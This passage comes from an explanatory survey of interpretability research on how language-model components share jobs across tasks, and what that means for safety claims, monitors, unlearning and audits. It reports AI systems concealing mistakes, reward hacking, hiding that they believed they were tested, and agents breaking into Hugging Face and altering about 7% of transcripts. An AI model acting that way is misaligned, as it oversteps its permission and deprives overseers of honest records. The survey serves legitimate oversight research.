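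A function vector seems to do more than raise the scores of likely answers, such as the names of capitals. Todd and colleagues tested this by building new vectors that favoured the same 100 words as the originals. For opposites, accuracy was 48.2% with the original vector and 4.8% with the new one. The original vectors also had much less effect when the researchers added them in late layers, which indicates that later layers have to process them further.

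Function vectors therefore seem to select a computation rather than a finished result. A model would gain little from computing the opposite, French translation and capitalised form of "true" before identifying which one the task needs. In the sentence about Anna, by contrast, both possible answers are already in the text.

The same vector can arise from different sets of heads. Adler and colleagues chose heads by how far their outputs on a task differed from those expected from the heads' average attention. On one task, only two of their ten heads were also chosen by Todd and colleagues' method. Yet both sets scored 0.40 with the better way of building a vector from each.

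### Adding a number in six dimensions

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such signal in more detail. Each prompt in the study contained five examples that added the same number k, from 1 to 30, to different inputs. If the examples turn 5 into 8 and 20 into 23, the model should turn 41 into 44. Llama-3-8B was right 87% of the time.

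The researchers first searched for a small set of heads whose average outputs would make the model add k when there were no examples. They found 33, which gave 85% accuracy. For 30 of these heads, they then replaced the average output for each k with an average over all values of k. Accuracy only fell to 79%, so three of the model's 1,024 heads carried most of the information about which number to add. The other 30 may mostly help with the format, such as by making the model answer with a number.

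Each of the three heads has 128 dimensions, but six accounted for 97% of the variation between values of k. Keeping only those six in each head lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%. In the head that the researchers examined most closely, the six dimensions formed two groups:

| Dimensions | What they track | Periods of the repeating patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The units digit of k | 2, 5, 10 and 10 |
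| Two | The approximate size of k | 25 and 50 |

A pattern with period 10 has the same value for 3, 13 and 23, so it can identify the units digit but not the tens. When the researchers kept only the four units dimensions, the model usually got the last digit right even when the answer as a whole was wrong. When they removed those dimensions, it usually got the last digit wrong.

The head collects this information mainly from the answers in the examples. If an example turns 5 into 8, the head picks up a signal for the difference, 3, at the 8. It does this even when k differs between the examples in a prompt. The head therefore performs the same operation for all 30 tasks: it passes on the difference between output and input, which later layers use to complete the addition.

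### How compact is the task signal?

Each of these signals occupies only six of the 4,096 dimensions in the model's residual stream, and some task signals occupy even fewer. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement such as "Paris is in England" and asked where Paris is. They instructed the model either to rely on the statement or to ignore it. In a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, they found a single direction in one layer that controlled which answer the model gave. The same direction worked in versions without this fine-tuning, and they found similar directions in Gemma and Mistral models.

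The size of the selection signal depends only partly on the number of options. One number is enough to choose between two sources, while choosing among 30 values of k takes more than one. In the mixed arithmetic model, patching the full selector state usually switched subtraction to addition, but no single direction did.

The task signal can also be easy to read in places where it has little effect. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied Gemma 3 models on question-and-answer prompts. A linear classifier could identify the task from almost any formatting token after the first example. But when the researchers copied activations into a prompt without examples, those from the colon just before an answer usually made the model perform the task, while those from most other tokens didn't.

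A single vector doesn't fully capture some tasks, even at the colon. On two counting tasks, vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the model's usual accuracy. When each answer combined several different tasks, the vector typically produced only the first part of the answer. Li and colleagues found that information about the later parts formed at the commas before them, but patching the commas alone didn't restore the whole task.

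A compact signal may also work by removing information that the task doesn't need. In *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that before a model sees any examples, its activations mix answers to many possible tasks. Given a person's name followed by "label:", the model might answer with a profession when the user wanted "male" or "female". They trained a filter that kept less than 1% of the stream's dimensions, and it raised accuracy on one sentiment task from almost zero to 88%.

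That result doesn't prove that the right answer was already there and the filter only had to remove the rest, because the filter evidently adds something too. The researchers trained it on correct answers, and they could retrain its output half to write "A" and "B" instead of "positive" and "negative".

Cho and colleagues' ablations are better evidence. As a model receives more examples, its activations concentrate in the dimensions that the filter keeps, and they identified heads that contribute to this concentration. In Llama 3.2-1B, ablating these heads reduced average accuracy from 71% to 55%, while ablating random heads reduced it to 67%. When the correct label didn't appear in any of the examples, ablating the identified heads reduced accuracy from 14.5% to 1.1%, while ablating random heads reduced it to 10.7%. But written instructions improved accuracy without producing the same concentration,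 and no filter helped with naming capitals. Removing information seems to be one way of selecting an answer, mainly when a model has to sort inputs into categories from examples.

Even if a compact signal is enough to change the task, the model may have others. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) locate the recoverable task information in a few dimensions but don't claim to recover the full circuit. In the addition study, the three heads could supply k almost by themselves. Yet when Hu and colleagues ablated those heads in ordinary prompts with five examples, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%, not to zero, so the model must have had other ways to find k.

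## Does sharing undermine safety claims based on circuits?

In the addition study, the three heads were nearly sufficient for giving the model the number to add, but only partly necessary. This distinction matters more when the behaviour is dangerous. If researchers find heads that are active when a model hides a mistake from its user, what a developer can safely do with that finding depends on whether the evidence shows the heads are sufficient for hiding the mistake, necessary for it, or both.

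### Five claims about a circuit

| Claim | Usual test | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution: the parts affect the behaviour | Ablate or patch them and measure the change | Very little |
| Sufficiency: the parts are enough to produce it | Keep them and replace everything else | Can hide a missing part |
| Necessity: the behaviour needs the parts | Ablate them and see whether it stops | Can make the claim true but uninformative |
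| No other jobs: the parts do nothing else | Examine them on a wide range of text | Contradicts the claim |
| No other route: nothing else produces the behaviour | Ablate the parts and look for prompts that still produce it | Makes the claim harder to defend |

Claims about contribution survive almost untouched. The ablations of head 1.4 show that it matters for induction, whatever else it does.

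Sufficiency is less straightforward, because a shared component needs something to select the right result, and a narrow test can miss that dependence. Suppose every test prompt asks for someone's home town, and an analyst keeps the proposed circuit but replaces each component outside it with its average output over those prompts. A component that signals "this question is about a place" has nearly the same output on every prompt, so replacing it with its average barely matters, and the circuit looks complete without it. If half the prompts asked about jobs instead, the average would no longer match the component's output on place questions, and the replacement would show that the circuit is incomplete.

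Showing that a component is necessary for a behavior can be uninformative if other behaviors need it too. For example, hiding a mistake and admitting one would probably both require the components that Li and Subramani found in the circuits for all six of their tasks. A test for necessity can also miss a component that has a backup, as it did with the borrow heads in the arithmetic models.

The last two claims in the table differ from the others because they are about every possible input. Testing one prompt can show that a head contributes to a behaviour on that prompt, but no number of prompts can show that the head never does anything else, since the next one might reveal a second job. Nor can testing more prompts prove that the model has no other route to the same behaviour. The Llama model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied searched a list differently depending on whether the question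 came before or after the list. An analyst who tested only one order could easily have concluded that the model had only one way to search.

Each way of using the mistake-hiding heads for safety relies on one or both of these claims. If a developer raises an alarm whenever the heads are active, there will be false alarms when the heads are doing any other job. Treating a conversation as safe because the heads are inactive is riskier, since the model may be hiding a mistake using other parts. If the developer removes the heads, the model may still hide mistakes using other parts, and it may also lose an unrelated ability.

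Safety research often starts with a concept, such as "refusal" or "deception", and looks for the parts of a network that correspond to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this approach from starting with the network's parts and asking what each one does. Starting with a concept can produce a good list of parts that contribute to it, but it doesn't require the researcher to find out what else those parts do.

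Sharkey and colleagues also define understanding as being able to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs requires something close to the claims about other jobs and other routes, but many practical goals require much less.

### What can 5,000 clean prompts rule out?

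The survey of head 1.4 used 5,000 prompts and found several behaviours. If a similar survey of another head found only one, that head could still have a second behaviour too rare to have appeared in the prompts.

If the second job appears in a fraction p of all prompts, the probability that n independent prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

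(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So

p ≈ 3 / n

With 5,000 prompts, the bound is 3/5,000, or about one prompt in 1,700. At that rate, the second job would appear about 600,000 times in a billion queries. The true rate may be much lower, but if it were higher than the bound, a sample of 5,000 would have contained at least one case more than 95% of the time.

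| Prompts with no sign of a second job | Upper bound on its rate | Cases in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 600,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if researchers recognise the second job whenever it appears. Researchers surveying attention patterns would have dismissed the link from "Ivory" to "a" as noise. If they recognise only half the cases, the bound doubles to 1.2 million in a billion queries.

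The prompts also have to be independent. If the researchers generate all 5,000 from 50 templates, and the second job depends on the template, they have tested only 50 independent cases. The bound is then about 6%, or 60 million queries in a billion.

The most serious assumption is that the sample resembles real use. Suppose that 2% of real queries are in languages missing from the sample, and that the head does its second job in every one of them. That makes 20 million cases in a billion queries, and no sample of the other 98%, however large, would reveal any of them. The BERT neurons that seemed to change their meaning between datasets show that this can happen with ordinary text. Attackers make the problem worse because they choose prompts for their effect, so they may often use a prompt that is rare in normal traffic.

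Instead of sampling at random, researchers can have a computer run a head or neuron over billions of tokens, then read only the places where it is strongly active. They can still miss a job that the component does only weakly. The weights can also rule some things out for every input. For example, a neuron can only add a multiple of its w_out. But limits like this don't restrict how later layers use the component's output.

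### Safety neurons that also serve helpfulness

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, provide the most detailed evidence about sharing in parts that matter for safety. They took Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters, trained them to follow instructions, and then trained a copy of each to prefer harmless responses. They ran both versions on the same text and ranked the neurons in the MLPs by how much their activations differed:

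change score = √(average squared difference in activation)

The researchers then had the version without safety training write responses to harmful requests. At each token, they replaced the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, 3–6% of the total, with those from the safety-trained version. This made the responses much safer, while doing the same with 20,000 random neurons had no effect.

Chen and colleagues say that the neurons recover over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance. By their published scores, however, the neurons sometimes close less than 90% of the gap between the two versions. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, they closed 81% of the gap in Gemma, 97% in Mistral and all of it in Llama 2. On HarmBench, another such set, they closed 71–82%. The neurons are therefore close to sufficient on BeaverTails and somewhat less so on HarmBench.

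Chen and colleagues don't claim that "safety neurons" do nothing else, though the name suggests it. When they looked at which words the top neurons promote in Llama 2, they found no safety-related content. One neuron promotes words about food, another conjunctions and another closing brackets. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how these neurons make responses safer.

The study also cannot rule out other routes to safe behaviour, because its safety training changed only the MLPs and the search could not have found changes in attention. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* uses a different search and a broader definition of a neuron, and finds that the parts most important for handling harmful queries are mostly in the attention layers.

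To see whether safety and helpfulness share neurons, Chen and colleagues trained further copies to prefer helpful responses and repeated the search. About 15,000 neurons were important to both. If each list contained 20,000 of Llama 2's roughly 350,000 MLP neurons, we would expect about 1,100 in common by chance. The safety and helpfulness rankings also resembled each other much more than either resembled the reasoning ranking, so the shared neurons aren't just those that any training would change.

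The researchers then swapped the activations of the shared neurons between the two versions. In the table, a higher harm score means the responses are less safe.

| Model | Helpful activations in the safe version: harm score | Helpfulness | Safe activations in the helpful version: harm score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | +9.7 | +9.3 | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral | +7.4 | +7.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |
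| Gemma | +2.8 | +2.1 | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In every case, one quality improved and the other got worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two goals require different activations from the same neurons, and that this explains the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that can come with safety training. Since a neuron can only add more or less of one vector, the two goals would require different values of the same number.

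This explanation calls for caution because the researchers measured helpfulness on BeaverTails, where many prompts ask for something harmful. Refusing such a request is safer and usually less helpful, whichever neurons are responsible, so the test itself creates a trade-off. A fairer test would also measure helpfulness on ordinary questions.

The training method also makes any other outcome unlikely, because it multiplies each neuron's activation by one learned factor that is the same for every prompt. If safety requires a lower activation and helpfulness a higher one, no single factor can satisfy both. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights, so a model could learn to lower the activation only for harmful requests. Chen and colleagues say they don't know how full fine-tuning would affect their findings.

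The swap also involved all 15,000 neurons at once. Some of them might matter only for safety and others only for helpfulness, even though both kinds of training changed them. Swapping smaller groups would show whether individual neurons serve both goals.

If safety neurons also serve other tasks, an auditor can't confirm that a model is still safe by checking that those neurons are intact. Training on another task could change how strongly the neurons fire without changing their output vectors. This might be one reason fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

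### Editing a shared part

The side effects of removing a component depend on how tasks share it. If it performs a general operation, removing it harms every task that relies on that operation. The harm can be serious, but anyone who knows the operation can predict which tasks to check. Job switching is harder to deal with because the damage appears outside the context the researchers were studying. For example, removing head 1.4 to stop some unwanted copying could also change how the model indents code, and tests of copying wouldn't reveal this.

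When a head has parallel outputs, an analyst can try to delete one result and leave the other. Suppose that the head writes 3u + 5v, as in the earlier example, and the analyst removes everything that lies along u. If c is the cosine between u and v, the strength of the result along v becomes

5 × (1 − c²)

| Cosine | Remaining strength along v |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 |

At a cosine of 0.9, the edit destroys most of the result the analyst meant to keep. Subtracting exactly 3u would avoid the damage, but the analyst can work out that amount only by also knowing v, and therefore knowing about the component's other job.

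This choice isn't available with neurons. Ablating the "John" neuron to remove a model's knowledge of the password-cracking tool could also weaken its answer about the fourth Gospel. Ablating one neuron probably wouldn't remove either fact, because a fact usually depends on many neurons. But a larger edit affects more neurons that could have other uses. Since these neurons generally represent related concepts, we might expect most of the side effects to affect related topics.

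Side effects also depend on how researchers choose the parts to remove. In Zheng and Shi's experiments, ablating heads identified using only capitals harmed factual recall much more than ablating heads identified using a mixture of relations.

Researchers often check for side effects with general tests. When Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet using features related to social bias and political ideology, it also measured the model's performance on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and on a set of biomedical questions. Chen and colleagues measured their patched models' perplexity on Wikipedia text, where higher perplexity means worse prediction. It rose by at most 0.5 from starting values between 4.9 and 7.5. Such tests are good at catching broad damage, but they can miss the loss of one narrow ability for the same reason that 5,000 prompts can miss a component's rare job.

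An edit can also fail to remove its target. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, such as information useful for cyberattacks. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of public models that had been trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge with those of the original models. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

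They compare the mechanism to a backdoor, a behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. Here, the trigger would presumably be the hazardous subject, and the behaviour would be giving a bad answer. Sharing may help explain why training produces this result. If the neurons that store the facts also serve harmless tasks, erasing the facts would make the model worse at those tasks, while adding something that disrupts its answers on one subject would do much less damage. That explanation is untested. Even if it is wrong, a low score on a test of hazardous knowledge is evidence that the model doesn't give the answers under the test's conditions, but not good evidence that another prompt or a little more training couldn't bring them back.

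### Where sharing helps

Sharing makes some safety work easier, because researchers who understand a general operation on one task also learn something about the other tasks that use it. For example, the inhibition heads that Merullo and colleagues studied on sentences about names also steered later heads in the expected way on questions about colours.

A monitor can benefit in the same way. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task properly. It can look different in a coding exercise and a research assignment, so a list of forbidden actions is likely to be incomplete. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and describes probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, that detect it in real time. If the same signal appears across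 many tasks, one probe can cover them all. But an unfamiliar kind of cheating may take a different route through the model, so success on known kinds doesn't show that the probe would catch it.

A detector can work even if its neurons also serve other tasks. A classifier that combines many neurons can still be right when one occasionally fires for an unrelated reason, as long as the others don't fire with it. Chen and colleagues trained such a classifier on BeaverTails to predict whether a model's response would be harmful, using the activations of safety neurons at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On other sets of prompts, it was right 79.4% of the time on average. That would be too many errors for a safeguard used alone, but the classifier could help decide which conversations need a closer look.

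Shone and Dunlap tested detectors that need no training. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and readouts of what their output vectors mean. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Used as steering vectors, the neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

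The same study found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. This form of sharing helps auditors because, if a fine-tuned model expresses a new behaviour through old neurons, descriptions of those neurons in the original model can help explain what has changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its earlier version and used the differences to develop methods for finding hidden behaviours from the weights.

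They tried this on three kinds of model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave:

- models with backdoors;
- models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely;
- models shaped by subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs seem unrelated to it.

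Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. These behaviours are useful test cases because the researchers already know what they are. An auditor of a commercial model wouldn't know whether it had any hidden behaviours, and an ordinary training run changes far more than one behaviour, so the comparison would be harder to interpret.

Claims about a stated set of inputs also remain valid when tasks share components. "On these prompts, ablating these heads reduces the rate of concealed mistakes by half" is still true if the heads do something else in poetry. When a model has a narrow use, the stated set can cover most of the inputs that matter. Suppose a company uses a model only to sort invoices, and it sorts a million a year. If the company finds no sign of a second job in a random sample of 30,000, the 95% upper bound is 100 cases of it a year. The company can repeat the check when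 it changes the model or starts to receive a new kind of invoice. A general assistant's inputs can't be limited this way, because its users can ask about anything.

### How much do developers rely on these tools?

Two of the leading research groups have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. The team acknowledged that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over long periods in complicated environments.

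The investigation of a serious incident in 2026 suggests how small a role such techniques can play. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR studied about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't examine its internals. They found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, which is a good reason to want evidence other than a model's own account.

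Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change of direction on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly tried to break models into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but over the previous year it had turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

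Some newer tools don't require knowing which component does which job. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The method uses the residual stream, which combines the contributions of every component, so an auditor can apply it without labelling any heads or neurons.

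Anthropic used these descriptions in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, the training rewards descriptions for how well the activation can be rebuilt from them, not directly for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods.

Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

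## Do features or other units solve the problem?

A description of the whole residual stream doesn't tell us which component does which job. If heads and neurons each have several jobs, we could split them into smaller units and hope that each unit has only one. Many attention heads need this, but neurons may not, since most of them may already have one main job.

Two heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 can be used to judge these attempts. Luger and colleagues suspect that a good method would split the line-width head into three units, one each for years, split words and line breaks, and keep the answer-selection head as a single unit. As of May 2026, they didn't know how to do this for a whole attention layer.

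### Splitting what the heads write

The simplest approach is to train an SAE on the heads' outputs. The SAEs that Kissane and colleagues used to survey GPT-2 Small take a layer's joined head outputs, before the multiplication by W_O, and rewrite them as

head outputs ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + a constant

Each feature has a fixed direction d and an activation f that is zero or positive, and most activations are zero at any given token. A unit is therefore one direction along which one or more of the layer's heads write.

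To measure faithfulness, the researchers put the SAE's version in place of the real outputs and calculated

loss recovered = 1 − (rise in loss with the SAE's version / rise in loss with the outputs set to zero)

In GPT-2 Small, the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recovered between 76% and 99% of the loss, depending on the layer, with an average of 3 to 21 features active at a time. The researchers could interpret about 80% of the features they sampled. In one layer of the larger Gemma-2B, the SAE recovered 75% of the loss, and they could interpret 66% of the sampled features.

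These scores are fairly lenient because they are measured against setting a layer's attention output to zero, which is a drastic change. If zeroing the output raises the loss by 0.5, a score of 80% means that using the SAE still raises it by 0.1. These errors could build up if SAEs replaced every layer at once.

The SAE separates head 10.2's two known tasks, with some features for repeated digits and others for strings in web addresses. It can also add detail that a head's label lacks. Earlier work had found that in sentences beginning "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave", some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but it had not identified exactly what the signal was. The SAE's features suggested that the signal encodes whether the name first appeared before or after "and".

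Kissane and colleagues tested this without the SAE. They replaced the attention outputs of two layers at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts. When those prompts had different names and extra text, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and", the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name. When the prompts differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", it kept 43%.

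However, an SAE of this kind doesn't explain the QK circuit. For the line-width head, it might give separate features for years and line breaks, but it wouldn't show why the head attends to a "1" in one place and a line break in another.

### Units that move information

A multi-token transcoder describes the movement of information as well as the result. Jermyn and colleagues trained theirs to predict a layer's output from its input across a whole text. Each feature reads one direction at an earlier token and writes one direction at a later token. In between, it uses its own mixture of the attention patterns of the layer's heads:

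feature's output at i = d × Σⱼ (w₁A¹ᵢⱼ + w₂A²ᵢⱼ + …) f(xⱼ)

Here f(xⱼ) is the feature's activation at position j, Aʰᵢⱼ is head h's attention from i to j, and the w's are the mixture weights. Several features can use the same head, so a feature that reads only line breaks could isolate one of the line-width head's tasks. In practice, one feature attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that the text was about to reverse.

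The main evidence for faithfulness is that features tied to a single head did worse. Jermyn and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain how they arise.

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads, which learn new attention patterns as they are trained to reproduce the layer's output (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*). Each head reads and writes a single direction, and only the most active heads contribute at any token.

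| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |

The best training set-up left about 11% of the variation in a layer's output unexplained. A set-up that kept the original heads' QK circuits fixed left 12.4% unexplained, so learning new ones helps a little. The units were about as easy to interpret as SAE features, but most of them were never active, a problem that attention SAEs share.

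In Pythia-160M, Lorsa produced separate units for acronyms and for the next item in a sequence, two jobs that a single head performs in the larger Pythia-1.4B. This doesn't directly test whether Lorsa can split a shared head, because nobody identified one in the smaller model and showed that these units came from it. About half of all the units drew at least 90% of their output from one original head, and the rest combined output from two or more heads. For example, one unit that copies "you" drew almost equally on two induction heads.

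Lorsa's units still share QK circuits, with 64 units per circuit in the smaller model and 128 in the larger one. He and colleagues found that units sharing a circuit often do related things, but some of these groups have no obvious theme. They kept the sharing because giving each unit its own smaller QK circuit made the approximation much worse.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) proposes starting each group of Lorsa units in the directions that one original head actively uses. This may make training easier, but if the units start out divided by head, finding afterwards that many of them belong to one head is weaker evidence that the model itself is divided that way.

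### Splitting the weights

These methods train a second network to imitate the first, so a unit may describe the output well without matching anything in the model's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper from April 2026, divides the weights themselves. It writes each matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads along one direction v and writes along another direction u. This resembles singular value decomposition, but the directions of different pieces need not be at right angles, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has dimensions.

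During training, a separate network estimates which pieces the model needs at each token, and the method penalises the number of pieces marked as needed. It checks the estimate by weakening or removing the other pieces, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. This is stricter than removing all the supposedly unneeded pieces together, which could miss two pieces that each matter but whose effects cancel out.

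The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needed 205 of them at a typical token. The last column below shows how far into training the original model had the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
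| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the pieces marked as needed | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces capture much of what the model does, but a good deal of ability is lost even though the differences in loss are small. The decomposition also fails under a sustained attack. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the predictions had moved by 0.83 in KL divergence, a standard measure of difference, and after 160 steps they had moved by 25. The researchers argue that complete robustness might not be desirable, but anyone making a safety claim would need to specify how much is enough.

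This method comes closest to splitting a shared head. Head 1 in layer 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. The researchers broke its attention score into contributions from pairs of pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix:

| Query piece | Key piece | What the pair does |
|---|---|---|
| 316 | 329 | Attends to recent tokens, especially the previous one |
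| 316 | 119 | Attends to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks |

Both pairs also affect other heads in the layer. Ablating query piece 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. The evidence for the punctuation job comes mostly from the weights and attention patterns.

The method separates the head's two jobs, but both use query piece 316. We couldn't tell from a label on that piece alone which job it was doing, and removing it to stop one job could damage the other. Piece 316 may perform one general operation, looking back through the text, while the key pieces determine what counts as a match. If so, the useful unit for an explanation is the query piece together with the key piece it's paired with.

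Even a single piece can have unrelated jobs. In some versions of the method, pieces seemed to do one thing when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative, much like the two poles of a neuron. The researchers added a penalty on pieces that the model needs often, which encourages the method to break them up.

### One operation in many pieces

Luger and colleagues point out that attention SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all break an operation such as copying into many units, even if the model performs it as a single operation. The methods do this because each unit writes along one direction, but the operation has to write along many.

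A little linear algebra shows how misleading the count can be. A sum of m single-direction units has an output of at most m dimensions. A head that copies anything it attends to, and uses all 64 of its dimensions to do so, requires at least 64 units. A head with three unrelated jobs might require only three:

| Head | Jobs | Smallest number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Copies any word, using 64 dimensions | 1 | 64 |
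| Has three jobs that each write along one direction | 3 | 3 |

Lorsa has separate induction units for "you", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features for particular words. An analyst who counted such units would conclude that an ordinary induction head has hundreds of jobs.

Splitting copying into narrower units can be useful, for example to someone who wants to stop a model from copying last names but not other words. But we can't tell from the units whether they belong to one operation or to several.

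One remedy is to group the features afterwards. Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features by the heads they use, and induction features clustered strongly. But group sizes varied smoothly. If operations were either narrow or, like copying, broad, we would expect many small groups and a few large ones. There was also no obvious point at which to stop merging groups, so the analyst still has to decide how broadly to define a job.

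Another remedy is to allow units with more than one output direction. Before the transcoders, the same team tried to train a wide attention layer with a penalty designed to separate simple associations while keeping induction together. Some of the layer's heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the team had trouble training it. They thought the approach could probably work, though not easily.

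Parameter decomposition avoids the related problem of dividing features more finely when more units are available. When the researchers gave it between half and four times the usual number of available pieces, it always used 6,500 to 7,000. Transcoders used almost every extra feature they had, which suggests that they were splitting existing features. But each piece of the weights still has only one output direction, so a broad copying operation still takes many pieces. The method includes a way to combine pieces into larger components, but the researchers rarely used it because they could usually interpret the pieces separately.

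### Features that serve many tasks

Even if a method found units with exactly one meaning each, different tasks could still share them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude Haiku 3.5 adds numbers and finds that some of the same features are active in very different contexts. One feature responds to the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and promotes a result ending in 5. It is active when the model computes 36 + 59, works out the year of a citation, or fills in a spreadsheet.

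One rule covers all these cases, so this looks like a general operation. Later features determine how the sum is used. The made-up examples below show what those features have to do. The second assumes a journal that published volume 1 in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

| Task | Last digit of the sum | What later features must do | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 5 | Supply the 9 and give the sum as the answer | 95 |
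| Year of volume 36 | 5 | Supply the century and decade | 1995 |
| (36 + 59) × 2 | 5 | Double the sum before answering | 190 |

An analyst who saw this feature only in scientific papers might label it "citation years", which describes when it fires in those papers but leaves out the addition. The label "6 + 9" is better, but we still can't tell from it whether the 5 will appear in the answer. In the third task, directly raising the score of answers ending in 5 would be a mistake. To find out what the feature contributes, we would have to change its activation in each task and follow the effect on later features.

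Larger models may have more of this reuse. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude Haiku 3.5 as in a smaller model. When the model is asked for the opposite of "small", shared features produce the concept of largeness, and the model then expresses it in the language of the question. So even if the label "large" is correct for a feature in every language, we can't predict from the label alone which word the model will write.

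### Active but irrelevant

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a measured example, from a small model, of a piece that often fires with little effect. Query piece 308 in layer 1 is strongly active on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seemed", but it is usually necessary only when the verb follows a word like "it", "there" or "here". In "there is", a key piece at "there" matches the query and draws attention to that word. In "she is", the query piece is just as active, but no key matches it well, so it changes very little.

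The label "linking verbs" would therefore score well on a test of when the piece is active, but a monitor based on it would raise many false alarms if only the "there is" cases mattered.

A unit's firing conditions can also change with the task. He and colleagues examined one Lorsa unit in Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of arithmetic:

| Operation | When the unit is active |
|---|---|
| Addition | The second number ends in 2 |
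| Subtraction | The smaller number ends in 2 |
| Multiplication | The second number is 2 or 12 |
| Division | The second number is 2 |

A label based on addition would wrongly predict that the unit is active for 5 × 32 and inactive for 32 − 57. Another unit has no clear connection to addition or subtraction, but in multiplication and division it responds to numbers around 62 and their multiples.

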